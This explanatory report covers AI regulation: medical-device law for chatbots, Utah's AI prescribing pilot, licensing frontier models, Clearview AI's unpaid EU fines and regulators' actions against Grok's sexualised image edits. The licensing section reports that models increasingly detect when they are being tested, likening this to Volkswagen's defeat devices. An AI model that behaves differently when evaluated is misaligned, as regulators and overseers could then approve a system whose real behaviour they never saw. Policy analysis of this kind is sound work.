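Whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends on its intended use. In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the EU, the intended use is the purpose that the manufacturer gives in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. A device that poses more than a low risk generally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it is sold in the United States, or a certificate from an independent testing body before it is sold in the EU. The FDA has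 authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

The rule makes sense for ordinary tools. The maker of a kitchen scale should not have to run a clinical trial because a nurse might weigh medicine on it. The rule works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer a medical question as fully as a specialised product would. The woman who damaged her liver after asking a chatbot about painkillers may have used a product that no medical regulator had examined. If the developer never offered it for medical use, the developer may not have needed a regulator's permission.

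A disclaimer does not always protect the developer, because American regulators can also infer its intentions from its advertising and the product's design. A company that promotes its chatbot with stories of patients who found the right diagnosis therefore risks having it regulated as a medical device. But knowing that many users ask about their symptoms is probably not enough to make a chatbot a medical device. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records and told them that the service was not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

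The FDA revised two guidance documents that same month. *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains a 2016 statute that exempts some software for doctors and other health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, and it may not analyse medical images or signals. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one, if only one is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *General Wellness*, the FDA says it does not intend to regulate low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle, such as many fitness trackers.

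Neither document creates a licence for general-purpose chatbots. The exemption for decision support does not cover software for patients, so a company that sells a chatbot for choosing painkiller doses at home should still need authorisation. The seller of a general-purpose chatbot can avoid that requirement by making no medical claim, which gives developers a reason to describe their products vaguely. The FDA could later read the statute more strictly, because its guidance does not bind the agency or the courts.

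### Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments

In the United States the FDA regulates medical devices, but the states decide who may practise medicine. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Nolla says the pilot is the first of its kind in the country. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for Utah patients with chronic conditions.

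Nolla's AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

This resembles California's staged approval of driverless cars, but the number of patients is small. If none of the first 500 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using if it causes a rash, but it would be much too high for insulin. The pilot's safety therefore depends at least as much on the short list of treatments as on the physicians' checks.

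Utah can only relax its own rules. Its approval does not exempt Nolla from federal device law or allow the AI to treat a patient in Nevada, and no treaty like the 1958 Agreement requires other states to recognise that approval.

### Could a frontier model have a licence?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to take a licence away. A licence works well if the regulator has a measurable standard, a defined use to judge and the means to test the product. Frontier models meet these conditions only in part:

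| | Robotaxi | AI for acne prescriptions | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers | A physician's judgement of each prescription | Tests of some dangerous capabilities, but no agreed limit on risk |
| Defined use | Carrying passengers on approved roads | Choosing from a short list of skin treatments | Almost anything a user asks for |
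| Ability to test | The DMV reviews test results and incidents on the road | Physicians review prescriptions | A few government institutes test models, largely by agreement with developers |

The standard for driving is unusually good because the cars can be compared with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned in an interview with Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software, so old miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current cars are. A good average can also hide a specific danger. The DMV banned Waymo from freeways because of what its cars did around road workers, regardless of their overall record.

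No such record exists for the worst harms people fear from frontier models, such as help with making a biological weapon. A regulator can test whether a model correctly answers difficult questions about viruses, but it would then have to estimate how much those answers help a real attacker, and experts disagree widely about that.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect tests, but a model may learn to do so without its developer wanting it to. In either case, a regulator could approve a product that behaves differently once people are using it.

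The hardest problem in licensing a general-purpose model may be that it has no defined use. A regulator can list the roads on which a car may drive, but not everything that people will ask a model to do. It could instead license particular uses, as Utah has done. A hospital or software company would then need permission before letting any model prescribe medicine. This would deal well with mistakes in medicine or driving, but it would not stop criminals from using the same model to write malicious software, because they would not apply for permission.

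### The case for licensing developers, and the objections

That gap is the main reason to license frontier developers as well as particular uses. A licence applies before anyone is hurt, so it can restrain even a company that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The developer would also have to produce evidence about its model to get permission, instead of waiting for a claimant to obtain it through a lawsuit. A foreign developer would need the licence to sell in the country, which would give the authority power over a company with no local office or assets.

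A licence would also be quicker to enforce than liability law. California took six days to restrict Waymo's permits, and none of the chatbot lawsuits has moved nearly that fast. The EU can already restrict or withdraw a model once it is on the market, but a licensing authority could refuse one before its release.

Critics reply that permission takes too long. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion into more of California on 21 November 2025. Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission the following January and received the commission's approval on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's. A frontier model could be out of date after a wait that long. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers do, each month that a regulator keeps a safe one off the road also leads to some avoidable injuries, and can lead to deaths.

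The FDA's partial answer is to let the maker of an AI device submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. This suits a program that reads X-rays, because its next version will do the same task. It would work less well for a frontier model, whose next version may have abilities that nobody predicted, and a regulator would most want to examine those.

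Licensing might also protect large companies from smaller rivals. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it would concentrate the industry, and that falling training costs would make it hard to enforce. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test cars with a driver and six that had received permits to test without one, and described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. These figures are weak evidence that licensing concentrates an industry, because self-driving cars are extremely hard to build, and that difficulty has probably eliminated more companies than the permit process has.

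For frontier models, the effect would depend on which developers the law covered. Safety tests and security audits would add little to the budget of a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but they could seriously burden a university or a start-up. A law could set a threshold that exempts smaller developers, but as training becomes cheaper, a small company will eventually be able to build a model as dangerous as today's largest. The legislature would then have to choose between letting that company operate without a license and extending the burden to many more developers.

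The third worry is regulatory capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates or lets them use its rules against competitors. Waymo's application is a small example of the second danger. San Diego's public transport authority, which regulates the city's taxis, and its taxicab advisory committee objected, partly because robotaxis would take business from taxi drivers. Commission staff rejected the objections because the Commission's rules limit the grounds for a protest and do not allow people to reargue settled policy.

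Those rules kept an established industry from using the permit process to block a competitor. They also excluded a more serious complaint from the transport authority, which said that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks and had done so during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. When two agencies share responsibility for a licence, each can refer complaints to the other, as the staff did here by answering that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

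Regulatory capture could be harder to avoid with frontier AI, because many of the few people who understand the most capable models work for the developers. A regulator would depend on the developers for information and perhaps for recruits. It could reduce that dependence by employing its own testers and publishing its reasons for granting a licence, but it would have to compete with the developers' salaries.

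These difficulties favour a modest licence for frontier developers. An inspector cannot yet certify that a general-purpose model is safe, but can check whether the company protects it from theft, reports serious incidents and can withdraw it quickly. The authority could make these duties conditions of the licence and suspend it if the company broke them. Separate permits could govern dangerous uses such as prescribing medicine, where regulators have better standards. Countries that wanted to recognise one another's licences would first have to agree on the tests, as members of the 1958 Agreement do for headlamps.

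## Clearview AI and its unpaid European fines

Five European data-protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company in New York, and none is known to have received any money. Fines are hard to collect from a company that keeps no money in the country that imposed them. A licensing authority can instead withhold something the company wants.

Clearview's software collects photos of faces from public websites and converts each face into a numerical code. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of the same face, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion and politics. Clearview's customers are mainly police forces and other government agencies. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos.

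The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful reason for using personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data such as face codes. The United Kingdom kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Clearview did not ask the people in its photographs for consent. The Dutch authority held that Clearview's business interests did not justify using their data without it, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

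### Five fines and no known payment

Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* gives the history of most of these cases. The campaign group and its allies filed complaints in five countries in May 2021, and some authorities also opened investigations on their own initiative.

| Country | Date of fine | Sum | Orders | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, erase the data, name an EU representative | Fine unpaid and data still held in mid-2025 |
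| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop collecting and delete | Still in the courts |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | No known payment |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete within two months | No proof of compliance; a further €5.2 million on 13 April 2023 |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with penalties for delay | Clearview calls the decision unenforceable |

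Austria's authority also found Clearview's conduct illegal, in May 2023, but did not fine the company or impose a general ban.

France tried hardest to increase the penalty for disobeying. Its data-protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Clearview to delete the data in December 2021, fined it the following October for not doing so, and gave it two more months to comply. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the CNIL added €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection authorities. The total reached €25.2 million within 16 months of the first order, but a larger fine puts no extra pressure on a company that does not expect to pay any of it.

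The EU countries' fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million. noyb says Clearview did not challenge these decisions and ignores them. When France fined the company, Hoan Ton-That, its chief executive at the time, said it had no clients or premises there and that EU privacy law did not apply to it (Fortune, 2024).

That statement also explains why the usual alternatives to a fine are weak here. Threatening to keep Clearview out of the European market would have little effect if it has no European customers. Blocking the service, as some governments have done with chatbots, would not stop its software from copying photographs that Europeans have posted online. *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (Claims Journal, 2024) reports that the Dutch authority also warned Dutch companies that they may not use Clearview. The authority can enforce that limit because it has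 power over those companies, but the limit protects people only from Dutch users of the database, so a police force in Texas can still search for the face of someone from Utrecht.

The GDPR requires many companies with no presence in the EU to name a representative there. Clearview never did, and the Dutch authority counted this as another violation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Customs officers can hold a company's toys at the border until it names a representative, but they can't do this to Clearview because it sends nothing through customs.

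### Why British law reached an American company

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. In October 2023 it won in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against decisions of the UK's Information Commissioner. The tribunal held that the Commissioner had no power over Clearview because the company's clients were foreign bodies doing police and national-security work. The Commissioner appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025.

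The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) summarises the two questions the judges had to decide. One was whether Clearview's activities were exempt from the GDPR, which does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview argued that this exemption covered a private company whose work was bound up with the core functions of foreign states. Otherwise, it said, a British regulator would be interfering with how other countries police themselves. The judges read the exemption more narrowly, as covering activities that EU member states have kept for themselves. Clearview is not a state, and selling to governments does not give it their immunity.

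The other question was whether the GDPR covered Clearview, a company outside Europe. The law applies to such a company if its use of data is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. The judges held that monitoring can be automatic and passive, without employees watching anyone, and can include storing sorted data so that somebody may profile a person later. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that they compared this to a CCTV camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording even if nobody looks at the film. The judges also noted that Clearview's pictures can show people drinking, smoking or attending a match. They added that the law applies to a company whose data use is related to monitoring by someone else, such as a police force that buys its searches.

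The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must accept that the Commissioner had jurisdiction and consider the rest of Clearview's appeal, including whether the company broke the law and whether the £7.5 million fine is the right amount.

Before that could happen, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission on 19 December 2025 to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal. The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds of appeal, based on a document filed by Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour itself and that its work is "related to" its clients' monitoring. It also argues that, even if the work is related, serving foreign states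 takes it outside the law. According to Privacy International, Clearview must win the first point and one of the other two.

Clearview seems more worried about the deletion order than the fine. It says that having to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That may be true, since a photograph often doesn't show where the person in it lives, and Clearview might not be able to find every British resident whose photographs it had to delete.

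### Why an American court will not collect the fine

If the Commissioner won on every point, the fine would be valid and Clearview would owe it, but the Commissioner could seize only assets the company has in the United Kingdom. International lawyers distinguish a state's jurisdiction to prescribe rules, which can extend abroad, from its jurisdiction to enforce them, which normally stops at the border unless the foreign state agrees to help.

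American courts have long refused to give that help with punishments. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825. The refusal covers civil fines as well as criminal sentences, and English courts follow a similar rule. Whether it applies depends mainly on the purpose of the payment. *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) concerned a New York law that made company directors liable for their company's debts if they had signed false statements about its capital. A creditor had won a judgment against a director under this law and wanted to collect in Maryland. The US Supreme Court held that the law was not penal in the relevant sense, because it gave a private remedy to a person injured by the wrong. If the director had instead owed a fine to New York, Maryland could have refused to collect it.

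Most states have adopted one of two model statutes on foreign money judgments, both of which exclude judgments for taxes and for "a fine or other penalty". New York, where Clearview has its headquarters, has such a statute. The exclusion does not strictly forbid judges to enforce a foreign fine, because the newer model statute lets them recognise judgments outside its scope out of respect for the foreign court. But the older rule against enforcing foreign penalties would still stand in the way. The orders to delete data also fall outside these statutes, because they are not judgments for money.

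Whether a US court treats a foreign order to pay as a penalty can depend heavily on who receives the money. French courts often back an order with an *astreinte*, a sum that grows while the defendant disobeys. In 2012 a French court set one at €2 million against an American art publisher, Alan Wofsy, in a copyright dispute over photographs of Picasso's work. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this was not a penalty under California's statute, partly because the copyright owner would receive the money. The CNIL's €5.2 million against Clearview works in a similar way, but it would go to the French state, so a court in New York would very probably treat it as a penalty.

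There are good reasons for the rule. Without it, an American judge could have to collect a Russian fine on a website that published criticism of the war in Ukraine, or else explain why Russia's laws deserve less respect than France's. Private claims raise this problem less often, because the court moves money from a wrongdoer to a victim, and most legal systems do that in much the same way. The rule's drawback is that it treats a privacy fine like any other punishment, even though the fine protects millions of people who each lost very little.

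Those people could sue for themselves, since the GDPR gives them a right to compensation. But a teacher in Rome who won €500 from Clearview would spend far more than that collecting it in New York. She would also have to persuade a judge there that the Italian court had jurisdiction under American standards, although Clearview had no office in Italy and sold her nothing. A large group of claimants could share the legal costs but would face the same argument about jurisdiction.

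### Serving notice, and pursuing the directors

Italy has asked for American help in officially notifying Clearview of its fine. In April 2025, three years after the fine, Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data-protection authority, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. Formal notice would make it harder for Clearview to claim that Italy had treated it unfairly, but it would not require an American court to enforce the fine. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that in June the fine was still unpaid and Italians' data was still on the company's servers.

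The Dutch authority has threatened Clearview's directors. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that directors are already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, according to Biometric Update. A Dutch fine on a director would be as hard to collect in New York as one on the company. But while Clearview can stay out of Europe indefinitely without losing much, its directors may one day want to holiday there, own property there or work for a European firm.

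noyb wants to add the risk of prison. On 28 October 2025, a date that comes from Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), it asked Austrian prosecutors to act against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR allows member states to create criminal offences for breaches, and Austria has done so. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, pointed out that authorities already run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bicycles.

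A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and no charges have been reported. Even a conviction would probably not lead to extradition from the United States, which normally extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries and carries more than a year in prison. The Austrian offence carries at most one year. That is just enough for a European arrest warrant, though, so a convicted manager could in principle be arrested on arriving in another EU country. Whether that risk would change the company's behaviour depends on how much its managers want to travel to Europe.

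### What Americans won in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue companies for misusing their biometric data. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and can ask a court to order the company to stop. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act in 2020 and settled in May 2022.

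The settlement set a hard legal limit by barring Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers once included private companies, but since the settlement, at the latest, they have been only federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an opinion for a federal appeals court in Chicago. It took one advocacy group about two years to get this permanent limit on whom Clearview may sell to. The limit does not stop Clearview from collecting faces or selling searches to the police.

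A separate group of lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in the database was less successful. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the parties agreed in 2023 that the victims would receive the value of 23% of the company if it were sold or listed its shares. A court-appointed official could instead sell that stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court approved the deal. The stake was worth about $52 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of $225 million for the company. The agreement put no new limits on the business. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and two members of the class complained that victims would earn more if Clearview expanded.

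Hamilton and the two other judges did not think that either feature made the settlement unlawful, but on 13 July 2026 they cancelled its approval because nobody had separately represented the people who would get the least. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. More than six years after the first suits, the victims in that case had received nothing.

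The retired judge who mediated the settlement said that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The penalties from the four EU countries, without the British fine, come to about $105 million at 2024 exchange rates. So even if New York's courts agreed to enforce them all, Clearview would probably go bankrupt before it paid, and the authorities would have to share what was left with its other creditors.

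Clearview does obey some US state privacy laws. Hamilton notes that when new state laws required it, the company extended its opt-out programme, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in the state. Vermont sued Clearview in April 2025 and could win a ban on its operating there. The most likely reason Clearview complies with some state laws but leaves its European fines unpaid is that it has customers to lose in the United States and assets that American courts can seize.

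## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators who acted on them

Unlike Clearview, the social network X has many users in Europe and an Irish company that runs the service there. Governments could therefore threaten its business when its chatbot, Grok, began undressing people in photographs at the end of 2025. Two governments blocked Grok within two weeks, and its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, restricted the feature within three. Neither of the formal cases in London and Brussels had produced a decision by early December 2026.

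### Eleven days of images

On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the network. A user could ask Grok to put a stranger in a bikini in her holiday photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. On about 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

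The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X once sued, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. The CCDH used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample (65%) were sexualised and 101 probably showed children.

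The estimate for children is imprecise because it is based on 101 images. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen that range. The 3 million figure is not a count of victims, because software that recognises a bikini cannot determine whether the person wearing it is real or gave consent.

Two other counts are broadly consistent with this. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. The definitions differ, but under any of these definitions, making such images was one of the main uses of the feature.

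### What each government threatened

| Authority | First formal step | Lever | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January: notice with a 72-hour deadline | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | Officials dissatisfied with X's reply in late January |
| Indonesia | 10 January: block | Access to the market | Conditional return at the start of February |
| Malaysia | 11 January: block | Access to the market | Access restored within two weeks |
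| United Kingdom | 12 January: investigation | Fines, or a court order to block X | Open; narrowed on 14 October |
| Brazil | 20 January: 30-day deadline | Daily fines and lawsuits | X's measures judged insufficient on 11 February |
| European Commission | 26 January: investigation | Fines, with suspension as a last resort | Undecided on 3 December |
| Dutch court | 26 March: ban | €100,000 a day for each defendant | No known appeal or payment |

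India threatened to remove X's protection from liability for what its users post, which platforms normally have. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that X responded by blocking more than 3,500 items and deleting over 600 accounts. Officials reportedly wanted X to fix the policies that had allowed the images, not just remove them. The threat is serious but indirect, because a platform without protection faces no penalty until someone sues or prosecutes it. X's protection may also be weaker because Grok makes the images itself. Chatbot companies face the same difficulty with Section 230 in the United States.

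Indonesia and Malaysia made access to Grok conditional. Malaysia restored it after X added safeguards. Indonesia also required Grok to register as an electronic system provider, which would give the ministry a company to hold responsible if the problem recurred.

Brazil's consumer agency, data-protection authority and federal prosecutors acted before their 30 days ran out. On 11 February they found that X had not shown that its measures worked, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes* reports that they gave X five days to comply. The data-protection authority also opened its own proceeding.

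In the United States, Grok kept running with little federal interference. California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. San Jose Inside's *CA Orders Elon Musk's AI Firm to Immediately Stop Sharing Sexual Deepfakes* says the letter relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that had come into force two weeks earlier. Such a letter is only a warning, and the attorney general would have to sue to enforce it. Baltimore sued xAI, X and Musk's rocket company SpaceX in March, accusing them of deceiving consumers, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*.

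It is hard to say which government's actions led X to change the product. X restricted the feature to subscribers before any country had blocked it. The stronger restriction of 14 January followed two blocks, a British investigation and a good deal of bad publicity, all within five days.

### A British law written for social networks

The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it quickly. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

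Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. Suppose two men each use Grok to make an image that undresses a colleague. One does it on X, where other users can see the image, so X's duties under the Act apply. The other uses the separate Grok app and keeps the image to himself. In a statement of 3 February 2026, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The Act requires age checks if the images are pornographic, but age checks would not protect the colleague.

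Other British laws fill part of the gap. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create such an image or ask for one, so the police could prosecute the second man. The Information Commissioner, who is still trying to fine Clearview, is investigating X and xAI over their use of personal data.

Ofcom gave X four days to explain itself in January and opened its case three days after the deadline. It then had to gather evidence, partly by testing X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March. Before it can fine X, it must issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. It had not issued a provisional decision by 14 October, when it dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography and kept the part about illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

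In the dropped part of the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography behind X's age gate, and X fixed this at once. But the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom has still not said whether X broke the law over the images that prompted the investigation.

### The European Commission's case

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. Before launching a new feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks, they must also assess it. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

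None of X's three published annual risk reports assesses Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. That seems right for the version of Grok that posts under its own account on X. If platforms could leave out their newest features, their assessments would miss the ones most likely to cause trouble.

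The Commission has already fined the Chinese shopping site Temu €200 million for a poor assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of studying Temu's own service (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). A company that never assessed the relevant feature would seem to be in a worse position. Still, the Grok case had been open for more than ten months when Vergnolle described it as unfinished.

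In 2026 the Commission also placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Those rules will not apply to smaller chatbots, however dangerous their features are. The EU has also amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" tools outright from the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that another rule will help if the Commission does not enforce the ones it has.

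### A Dutch court acts in five weeks

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch charity that fights online sexual abuse, decided the regulators were too slow. On 19 February 2026 it asked a court in Amsterdam for an emergency order against xAI and X's American and Irish companies. The court issued an order 35 days later.

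The companies said that they shared the charity's aims and had already solved the problem. On 9 March their lawyers still denied that Grok could make intimate images of real people without consent. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) also notes that the companies contradicted themselves by claiming that Grok could not produce child abuse images while arguing that nobody could guarantee full compliance.

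The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is merely a tool. The judge did not have to decide whether the companies were liable alongside the users. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to prevent the harm, and that was enough for an injunction. This route requires less proof than a claim for damages. The families suing OpenAI have to prove a defect and what it caused, whereas Offlimits had to show only that Grok was plausibly still producing unlawful images.

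The judge set a hard legal limit on a capability by banning xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands, unless those people explicitly consent, and from making or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its network while Grok breaks the ban. Each company that disobeys owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so after 100 days it owes nothing more unless a court renews the penalty.

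These penalties should be easier to collect than Clearview's fines. EU rules require Irish courts to enforce a Dutch judgment against X's Irish company once a Dutch court has fixed the final sum. Even in California, where xAI is based, Offlimits could cite the ruling on the Picasso photographs to argue that the money is not a penalty. However, the copyright owner in that case was protecting its own property, which Offlimits is not.

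The judgment is provisional, and who is liable for Grok's images remains unsettled elsewhere. The British MP Jess Asato has sued xAI in the High Court in London over sexualised images (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). xAI has also sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Both the man and the company could be responsible, so xAI's lawsuit does not settle Asato's.

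### "In jurisdictions where it's illegal"

In January xAI said it was blocking images of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it did not name the jurisdictions, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026).

To do this, a service first looks at the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Commercial databases record which country each block of addresses is probably in. The service can check the result against the user's phone number, payment card or app-store account. It then applies that country's rules, so a request it blocks in London can still work in Houston.

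Geographic restriction lets a state apply a limit within its borders without imposing it on other countries. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it said that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. X has since agreed to withhold accounts run by banned terrorist organisations from users in Britain, without promising to remove them elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2019 that EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide under the "right to be forgotten".

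The method suits laws that differ from country to country. Australia's online-safety regulator, for instance, said the Grok images of children it had reviewed by mid-January did not meet the country's legal definition of child sexual abuse material, according to Insurance Journal's *Factbox*.

But a user can get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The company also has to keep an accurate list of laws, which outsiders cannot check unless the company publishes it. A picture made legally in Houston can appear on a phone in London a second later unless X also hides it there.

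A more basic problem with restricting intimate images by location is that the user and the victim can be in different countries. If xAI stopped Grok from undressing people in photos only for users in the Netherlands, a man in Texas could still make such an image of a woman from Utrecht, and her colleagues could still see it.

The Dutch order avoids this because it protects people who live in the Netherlands wherever the user is. X's American company does not serve the Netherlands, so the order against it covers only images of Dutch residents, whose injury occurs in the Netherlands. The judge declined to rule on what that company does abroad with images of fictional children.

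Offlimits (2026) says that the ban applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where victims live. That is not in the order, and xAI would not breach it by generating an undressed image of someone who lives in Canada. But Offlimits is probably right in practice, because software can guess where a user is but cannot tell from a photograph where the person pictured lives, as Clearview has also found. The only safe way for xAI to comply is to refuse to undress anyone who has not consented. xAI says it has applied its safeguards globally since 20 January.

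A rule for 18 million people can therefore end up protecting billions. Few governments will object in this case, since hardly anyone defends a right to undress strangers in images. They would be much less receptive if a country that punished insults to its king used the same reasoning to suppress cartoons of him worldwide.

### Does blocking work?

A government blocks a website by ordering internet providers to stop translating the site's name into an address, or to drop traffic sent to that address. It can do this within hours, without help from the company or the company's home state. The company loses its users in that country until it agrees to terms.

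Brazil provides the best evidence that blocking X can make it comply. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the whole network after X refused to suspend certain accounts and no longer had a legal representative in the country. X then suspended the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines, and the court restored access in October, less than six weeks after the block began.

Blocking X in Brazil harmed millions of people who had been using it lawfully. Blocking Grok alone does less damage but is less effective. Internet providers can block Grok's own website and app, but Grok also works inside X. Because X encrypts its traffic, providers generally cannot separate requests to Grok from other activity on X. To stop access there, the government must block all of X or rely on X to switch Grok off.

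Users can get around a block with a VPN, just as they can get around geographic restriction. A block also does not stop users abroad from editing photographs of the country's residents. It is more useful for bargaining with a company than for protecting residents, and that bargaining works only if the company wants the country's users back.

Democracies with strong protections for speech block services sparingly. Ofcom would have to persuade a court that blocking X was appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm, and says it is unlikely to make such requests routinely. A court could also order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from X. This seems the better first choice because it would put pressure on the company without cutting off its users.

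### Washington's objections

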